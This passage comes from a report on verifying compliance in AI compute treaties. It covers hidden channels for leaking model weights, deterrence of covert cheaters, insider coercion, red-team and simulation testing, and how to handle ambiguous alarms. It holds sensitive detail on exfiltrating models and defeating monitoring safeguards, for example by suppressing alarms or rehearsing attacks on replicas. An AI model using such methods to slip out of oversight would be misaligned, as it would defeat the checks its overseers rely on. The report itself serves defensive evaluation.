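The prover could also hide information in the data that it is allowed to send. Recomputation has to tolerate small differences in output, and a cheat can use these to carry a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape in this way. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second,

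200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

which is enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that the cheat controls all of its output. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 46 days. Better methods for reproducing outputs exactly could close most of this gap, and the evaluator should ask how close a match the scheme requires.

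Other hidden channels bypass the data cables, because equipment can leak signals by radio, through power lines or as sound. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that trying to stop every leak would be needlessly expensive. It recommends limiting leaks to a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking a model with 70 billion eight-bit parameters would take more than three years.

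According to the survey, the defender can probably have the advantage in a guarded data centre. Shielding, filters, sensors and unannounced inspections would support one another, and the equipment might cost less than 1 per cent of the value of the cluster. That estimate excludes guards and the hardware that inspectors would destroy. It comes from three weeks of research, and someone would still have to build a prototype and attack it. The survey also leaves open whether taking machines apart would reveal the best-hidden devices.

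A limit of 5,000 bits per second still allows about 54 megabytes a day, enough for millions of words of text. It protects against the theft or secret use of a large model elsewhere, but not against a cheat who only wants to send out research findings. A 200,000-GPU cluster could leak 8,000 times as much through its outputs, so an evaluator should ask about the permitted outputs before recommending more shielding.

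### When the chance of detection deters a cheat

All these designs leave some ways to cheat, so their supporters also rely on deterrence. Tamper-evident enclosures are also meant to deter the covert adversary, an idea from cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* developed the idea for cases where perfect security would be too inefficient. Its protocols guarantee that honest participants will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a certain probability, called the deterrence factor.

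In the basic protocol, one participant prepares two scrambled copies of a calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it. A participant who alters one copy has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to 90 per cent. The protocol is meant to deter cheating rather than make it impossible, so a cheat may still succeed.

For compute verification, let *q* be the chance of detection, *L* the loss from being caught and *G* the gain from cheating. A covert adversary is deterred if

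*q* × *L* > *G*.

If the gain is worth $2 billion and the loss $10 billion, *q* has to exceed 20 per cent. A safeguard that detects only 5 per cent of attempts would not deter a single attempt. But a long training run may require the cheat to fool the safeguards every day. If each of sixty days brings an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, the overall chance is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

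The expected loss is then about $9.5 billion, so the cheat does better by obeying the rules. In this example, five days would be enough to deter it. Weak safeguards can therefore be valuable if a cheat has to get past them repeatedly.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Three of the cases below start with the same 5 per cent chance on the first day but lead to very different results.

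| What happens on each of the sixty days | Chance of detection over all sixty |
| --- | --- |
| The safeguards have a fresh 5% chance of noticing the cheat | 95% |
| There is a 10% chance that the safeguards can see the cheat's method at all, and if so they notice it half the time | 10% |
| There is a 5% chance that the safeguards can see the method, and if so they always notice it | 5% |
| The safeguards have a fresh 5% chance, but a coerced official closes every alarm | Near zero |

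An evaluator who receives only the daily figure cannot tell these cases apart. The evaluator would do better to ask what would have to change for the safeguards to catch something on Tuesday that they missed on Monday. New inspectors or a new random sample would count, but another day with the same sensor and official would not.

The last row also shows why averaging over the risk of coercion is misleading. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the prover controls the official. The average chance of detection is then 0.7 × 95 per cent, or about 67 per cent, which seems high enough to deter cheating. But the prover knows whether it controls the official. If it does, its chance of being caught is close to zero, so it can cheat.

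Aumann and Lindell's guarantee applies only if the participants who detect cheating are honest. To meet that condition, the taps and meters should send every alarm to both governments at once, so that no official can close it alone. Each side could also send a copy to a third country. A coerced official could still argue that an alarm was a harmless fault, but could not stop others from seeing it.

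Detection also has to lead to a penalty. In the basic version of the covert model, an honest participant who catches a cheat has no way to prove it to others. *Calling Out Cheaters* proposes a version that gives the honest participant a certificate proving the cheating. The participant can publish the certificate without revealing its own secrets, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. The paper suggests that fear of public humiliation or legal trouble would make even a small chance of detection enough to deter cheating.

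That may be true of a company with customers to lose. But a government could call the certificate a forgery, and the accusation would be more plausible if an attacker had stolen one of the signing keys. If other governments are unsure whom to believe, *L* may be much smaller than promised in the agreement.

### Rehearsals and violations that happen only once

Practising on copies of the equipment especially helps the cheat in the middle two cases in the table, because it can find out in advance whether the safeguards would detect its method and, if so, choose another. The verifier may still believe that *q* is 5 per cent when the cheat has reduced it to almost nothing.

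Rehearsals can still leave a cheat unsure of escaping detection. If an attack works on a replica 300 times in a row, the cheat can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of detection is less than about 1 per cent per attempt. But a 1 per cent daily chance adds up to about 45 per cent over sixty days. To be equally confident that the sixty-day chance is below 5 per cent, the cheat would need about 3,500 successful rehearsals. A state could automate that many software attacks, but would find it much harder to open and reseal 3,500 enclosures by hand.

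A replica also cannot show which inspectors the verifier will choose or whether a particular guard will notice something odd. Baker and colleagues suggest letting outside experts examine some parts of a scheme while keeping others confidential. The MIRI survey gives the example of a verifier that announces the minimum sensitivity of its sensors but not their actual sensitivity. The prover will want to examine any equipment in its building, which limits what the verifier can keep secret. Random choices made at the last moment are therefore the most reliable source of uncertainty.

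Repeated checks offer little protection against a cheat who needs to succeed only once. Copying a finished model might take a single transfer, and a keyholder can approve malicious software with one signature if the devices accept it. If the cheat has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and would then lose $10 billion, deterrence works only if the gain is less than $500 million. Even a violation that takes a week will probably finish before it is detected if the daily chance of detection is 5 per cent, because the verifier would need 14 days to have at least an even chance of catching it.

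Deterrence could fail completely if a government believes that a forbidden model would give it a decisive military advantage. The gain might exceed any penalty that other states could impose, and the advantage might also make the penalty harder to enforce. For such violations, the evaluator should look for safeguards that prevent the act or delay it long enough for someone to intervene, rather than rely on a high chance of detecting it afterwards. The three-day wait before new software takes effect is one safeguard that provides such a delay.

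An unresolved common cause can damage an agreement even if nobody exploits it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that verification may fail just because states think the monitoring is likely enough to have been subverted. They might then demand to see everything that runs on each other's chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. That check would need far fewer columns in the grid because it requires no taps, signing keys or analysis cluster, but the owner would lose all use of the chips.

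## Testing by simulation and reporting what was not tested

An evaluator can find a common cause on paper, but needs an exercise to learn whether anyone would notice an attacker exploiting it. Evaluators may not blackmail a keyholder as a test, and secretly putting a real backdoor into a working data centre would be reckless. They therefore use exercises that each imitate part of an attack, and they need to report which parts the exercises left out.

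### Giving the testers an insider's access

In an *assumed-compromise test*, the testers start with one person's access, or control of one device, and try to obtain a false verdict of "compliant". In the invented data centre, they could use one keyholder's authority to try to release a harmless update that only adds a line to a log. This would show whether the taps and the analysis cluster reject updates that lack a second signature. If they do, the testers can put an obvious but harmless mistake in the next update and see whether the second keyholder spots it before signing.

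A similar test works for hardware. The testers swap a few taps for test units whose readings they control, run an undeclared job, and see whether the power meters or the recomputation expose it. The test assumes that a backdoor has already escaped inspection, so the testers don't have to build a hidden one.

Let *p* be the chance that an attacker corrupts a particular person, and *h* the chance that the resulting violation goes unnoticed. The risk from that person is *p* × *h*. An assumed-compromise test helps to estimate *h* but reveals nothing about *p*. Suppose the testers use the alarm analyst's access to hide ten trial violations, and other staff notice seven. Then *h* is about 30 per cent, and if *p* is somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, the risk is between 0.3 and 3 per cent. (The inputs and results in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.)

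With only ten trials, *h* could be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if staff had noticed all ten. The trials also become less realistic as staff learn to expect them, so the evaluator should spread them over months.

Testers with borrowed access also lack an insider's knowledge. An analyst knows which colleague never reads the log and which week everyone is on holiday. The evaluator can ask an analyst to volunteer to advise the testers, which makes the exercise harder to pass and more informative. The 11 entries in the trust inventory form 55 pairs, too many to test one by one, so the evaluator can use the dependency grid to choose the pairs that would defeat the most safeguards.

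### Talking through a threat

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented crisis while a facilitator adds new events. For the data centre, the facilitator might begin with both keyholders receiving threats against their families on the same Sunday evening, as in the Northern Bank robbery. The participants then decide whom the keyholders can call, who may block a software release, and what happens if that person is asleep or works for the government making the threat.

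These discussions are cheap and good at finding gaps in authority. The group may discover that only the two keyholders can cancel a release, or that nobody has the legal power to grant the amnesty in the staff handbook. They are also the only exercises that can cover pressure from a government without involving that government.

A tabletop exercise is a poor guide to what a frightened person would do. Most participants will say they would report the threat, but in the experiment MITRE describes, most mock approaches went unreported. An evaluator should record what the rules allowed people to do and ignore predictions about how brave they would be.

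The scenarios should use fictional people. Asking participants what would work on them, or basing a scenario on someone's real debts, would be unkind and would create a record that a blackmailer could use, which the scheme is meant to avoid. Participants should be able to leave without giving a reason, and the notes need the same protection as the inventory.

### Hiding harmless changes among the devices

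A blind trial, like the one on chips in 2023, measures how often honest inspectors find an alteration. It can use the same kind of harmlessly altered taps that help expose a coerced laboratory technician. In the data centre, a small team could place 20 of these altered taps among those the inspectors will examine.

If the inspectors find 16 of the 20, the estimated detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 56 to 94 per cent. If 100 of the 10,000 taps are altered, the earlier sample of about 370 is enough at a detection rate of 80 per cent, but at 56 per cent the inspectors would need about 525. A cautious evaluator would ask for the larger sample or a longer trial.

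Planting too many altered devices can make inspectors look better than they are, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 study, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. Real tampering would probably be rarer still. The trial should therefore mix the 20 altered taps with hundreds of ordinary ones, and count how many ordinary taps the inspectors wrongly report.

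The result applies only to the kinds of change the team planted. Inspectors who find every extra component may still miss a swap between look-alike cells. The team should deposit a sealed list of the planted taps with both governments before the trial. Otherwise, if inspectors find a cheat's tap, the cheat could claim it was part of the test, or someone could forget a planted tap and leave it in service.

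### Drills with volunteers

Duress signals and reporting lines need drills because they may fail for mundane reasons, such as a changed phone number. In a drill, volunteer keyholders use the duress passcode on a day they choose within an agreed month. The evaluator records how long the signal takes to reach each office and whether anyone nearby could tell that it was sent.

The second measurement can be quite precise. A colleague watches a keyholder log in 20 times, ten of them with the duress passcode in random order, and guesses which logins used it. Someone guessing at random would get about ten right, and would get 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. A score of 15 or more would suggest that an attacker in the room could also see the signal.

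Nobody should threaten the volunteers, visit their homes or involve their families, even as part of the simulation. Volunteers should be able to stop at any time, and the report should give results by role rather than by name, so that a poor result does not harm anyone's career. Someone outside their management chain should check on them afterwards. Responders must treat every signal as real until they confirm through a separate channel that it is a drill, because a real threat could arrive in the same month.

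A successful drill shows that a call for help would get through, but not that a frightened keyholder would make it.

### The nuclear regulators' assumption about insiders

Nuclear regulators avoid estimating *p* by assuming that an insider will help the attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this through a *design-basis threat*, a written description of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to defeat. Its long-standing rule includes attackers helped by a knowledgeable insider, who may supply information, open doors, disable alarms or join the assault. The rule also covers an insider who acts without outside help. In effect, the regulator sets *p* to 1 and requires the plant to reduce *h*.

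The Commission also tests the plants with mock attacks, in which the attackers use simulated weapons. A 2005 law required it to arrange one at each site at least once every three years. The public can read the outline of the threat but not details such as the number of attackers.

Compute verification could borrow this approach, but it would need a different list of attackers, because the main suspect in an agreement between rivals is a foreign government. Another of the Commission's rules excuses plants from designing defences specifically against attacks by foreign governments and other enemies of the United States, on the assumption that the state will deal with them.

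The process for writing the threat also needs care. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Commission's staff had changed parts of a draft after hearing from the nuclear industry. The changes made the threat appear to depend on what companies thought they could reasonably defend against. The problem would be worse in a treaty, because a prover that meant to cheat would help write the threat.

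A reasonable design-basis threat for the invented data centre would assume that any one insider, on either side, gives the attacker full help, that one event may affect both keyholders, and that every device from any one supplier may be altered. The two governments should agree on this threat before anyone installs the equipment, so that the designers know what to defend against and the evaluator knows what to test. The prover's government may also give orders to all its citizens at the site, but no set of exercises could reproduce that, so the finding has to cover it separately.

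### What current tests cover

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month plan for attacking a verification system, the most ambitious such plan made public. The company is fitting its equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. Amodo describes the testbed as already operating, but Lucid's announcement says the project is just starting and lists the working 16-chip demonstrator among the things it will deliver by the end. The announcement contains no attack results.

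The system is meant to check where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. A separate circuit board starts before each server, checks the components' firmware and signs the power readings. The processors attest their software and the loaded model, while network equipment limits traffic and logs it without storing its contents. An "Assurance Node" inside the cluster then compares these signals with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt.

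Lucid says that several overlapping layers keep the system from relying on a single root of trust. But a node that compares every signal and writes every receipt is an obvious place where one compromise could defeat all the layers. An assumed-compromise test could settle this by giving the red team control of the node and checking whether anyone outside would notice a false receipt.

The testing arrangements are unusually strong. Lucid does not see the host institute's test plan in advance, and the two agree before testing on how to publish the results, including negative ones. The planned attacks cover firmware and debugging connections, attestation, power readings, network traffic, side channels and physical tampering. They do not include coercion or backdoors that a supplier adds before delivery. A clean result would therefore be little evidence about either, although the tests of firmware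 and physical tampering could show what an intruder might do after installation.

Some of the targets for success are also modest. One allows the estimate of computing from power readings to be wrong by up to 10 per cent, which is equivalent to three days' work in a 30-day month. Another requires Lucid to fix every serious vulnerability that the testers find, but it does not cover the ones they miss. Lucid says that the system is not treaty-grade and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest parts of scaling to be the number of devices and checking their installation.

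Amodo's Verification SitRep, a progress report on the field, grades the individual parts of a recomputation-based scheme. According to Lucid, the algorithms have made significant progress, but these parts are "not on track":

- security of the servers that re-run the work
- reporting of verification results
- assurance that installers have fitted the taps correctly
- physical security and audits

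No one has started red-teaming recomputation. Lucid has an interest in quoting low grades, since its project is meant to raise them. Amodo, which gave the grades, has less reason to be harsh about its own field.

Tests of single components are more common than attacks on whole systems. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports experiments on checking that a prover has erased a machine's memory, leaving no undeclared model or data there. The verifier sends a short starting number, which the prover uses to calculate enough values to fill the memory, overwriting whatever was there. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows too little time to recalculate them, so a prover that kept other data in those locations will fail.

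Amodo estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, based on speeds it measured on H200 hardware. Disks are much slower to wipe. A one-terabyte disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, and 15 terabytes could take more than a day. These tests measured speed without anyone trying to cheat. Amodo also had to correct its first set of figures because they left out part of the security requirement, which is a good reason to have outsiders check even a safeguard's arithmetic.

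The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a contest that would come closer to real cheating. Each team would get a small cluster, run real AI work on it and make mock agreements with the other teams. Prizes would go to teams that break an agreement without being caught and to teams that prove another team broke one. An organiser could add a volunteer to each team who secretly works for a rival, which would bring insiders into the contest without threatening anyone.

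The contest would give testers a reason to hide what they are doing, which most red teams lack. But they would be competing only for prize money, and they would have months, while a state might have years. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to test a full pilot data centre. These are still proposals, and few people are available to carry them out. IFP cites an estimate, which it calls optimistic, that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

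### Deciding what an ambiguous alarm means

The organisers of an exercise know why an alarm went off, but in normal operation nobody knows at first. Cankaya notes that a mismatched hash does not show whether someone cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the software mishandled an unusual case. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but if the verifier accepts every excuse, a cheat can pass off failed attempts as malfunctions.

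The accusation may also be false. A verifier could invent an alarm to embarrass its rival, or provoke one to gain access to secrets. The table shows some evidence that can help separate the three explanations, though none of it is conclusive.

| Explanation | What would support it | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The same error occurs on honest test equipment, at about the same rate | Repeat the job on machines that each side trusts |
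| Tampering | Errors cluster around certain jobs, rooms or repair visits, or other safeguards also show gaps | Seal the device jointly and have two laboratories examine it |
| False accusation | Only the accuser has a record of the alarm, or the record appeared late | Compare the copies that both governments and a third country received at the time |

The verifier should allow for some mismatches caused by honest faults, and the parties can set this allowance by testing the equipment before the agreement starts. Suppose honest machines produce one mismatch in every 10,000 re-runs, and the verifier re-runs 50,000 pieces of work a month. An honest prover will then average five mismatches a month. If the faults are independent, it will have 12 or more in only about 0.5 per cent of months, but over ten years it has a 48 per cent chance of reaching 12 in at least one month. If the verifier finds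 12 mismatches in a month, it should therefore investigate before accusing anyone.

A cheat who knows the limit could try to stay below it. If hidden work causes four extra mismatches a month, the total will reach 12 in only about one month in five. Over a year, though, the prover would have about 108 mismatches instead of 60, a total that would almost never occur by chance. The budget should therefore have a yearly limit as well as a monthly one. Cankaya gives another reason for a budget: each deliberate fault can leak one bit of information to the verifier.

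Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous evidence, in rough order of severity:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. It investigates the suspect site or activity more intensively, for example by taking larger random samples.
3. The parties allow more intrusive checks. The tests may release more than a pass or fail, and people may read the declarations, starting with the prover's own employees. In the last resort, the verifier's experts read the code.
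4. The prover switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.
5. The enforcing parties impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, so that a string of ambiguous violations is not free.

Each step needs a deadline, because a forbidden training run could finish while a commission is still exchanging letters. Three days for an explanation and two weeks for a closer investigation might be reasonable. The parties should agree beforehand what happens if the prover refuses to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest defining refusal as a violation in itself, and note that nuclear inspectors can presume refusal points to something worse.

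Pausing 10,000 H100s for a week would cost about $3.4 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. That is small next to a suspected breach of a major treaty, but a verifier could do real damage by demanding pauses repeatedly. One remedy would be for the verifier to pay for any pause that ends with a finding of a fault.

Cankaya wants the procedure to reliably attribute the alarm to either technical error or malice, which is a sensible aim but will not always be possible. A laboratory may find that a tap was altered but be unable to tell whether the prover, the supplier or a third country did it, and a country that wanted to wreck the agreement would have a motive to plant an altered tap. Forcing a choice in such cases would present a guess as a finding. The procedure should therefore allow "unresolved" as an answer, with fixed consequences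 such as replacing the device and inspecting the hall more often for a year.

### A one-page finding for the invented data centre

The final report should label every important threat as tested, simulated, argued or untested. A threat is *tested* if someone carried out the attack on the real equipment, and *simulated* if an exercise stood in for part of the attack. It is *argued* if the only evidence is reasoning, calculation or a reading of the design, and *untested* if there is no useful evidence either way. The labels describe the evidence, not how safe the scheme is, since a test can show that a safeguard fails.

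The finding below uses invented results.

Claim: between January and June, the site ran no training job above the agreed size except those its owner declared.

Attacker assumed: a state that makes cheating a top priority, with help from any one insider, from both keyholders together or through one supplier.

The claim has not been established. The verifier found no sign of a violation, but one official can close every alarm without anyone noticing, so the lack of confirmed alarms is weak evidence that the claim is true.

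| Threat | Evidence | Result | What would change the assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on software or protocols | Tested | A red team found no way in after three months | A new attack, or a major software change |
| Coercion of one keyholder | Simulated | Taps and cluster rejected an update with one signature | A device that accepts one signature |
| Coercion of both keyholders at once | Simulated, by discussion only | Staff took 20 hours to agree who could block a release, and releases take effect at once | A three-day wait before each release, and a successful repeat of the exercise |
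| Coercion of the official who closes alarms | Simulated | The official's access was enough to close ten trial alarms, and nobody noticed for 30 days | Alarms that go straight to both governments, and a successful repeat of the test |
| Failure of the duress signal | Simulated | Nine of ten signals reached both offices | A repair to the tenth route, and a new drill |
| Tampering with installed taps | Simulated | Inspectors found 16 of 20 planted taps | A larger trial, or a real altered tap |
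| Backdoor in the tap's design | Argued | Experts from both sides read the design, but nobody matched it to the finished chip | Taps from a second company on 29 random cables |
| Backdoor in the meter part that the tap company supplies | Untested | None | An examination of the part, or a different supplier |
| Orders from the prover's government to its citizens at the site | Untested | None | Foreign staff in each post that can suppress evidence |

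Outside the claim: training on undeclared chips, work at other sites, and jobs before January or after June.

The evaluator would consider "compliant, with moderate confidence" for a later period if alarms went directly to both governments, releases had to wait three days, and the two companies' taps agreed. These safeguards would not improve the evidence for January to June. To change the verdict for those months, the verifier would need to recover the original alarm records from the cluster and have people outside the official's control review them. A confirmed altered tap, or a group of mismatches that the prover cannot explain, would change the verdict to "suspected violation" and start the agreed investigation.

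Expiry: the finding lapses after 12 months, or earlier if the site changes its tap supplier, its keyholders or the software on its taps.
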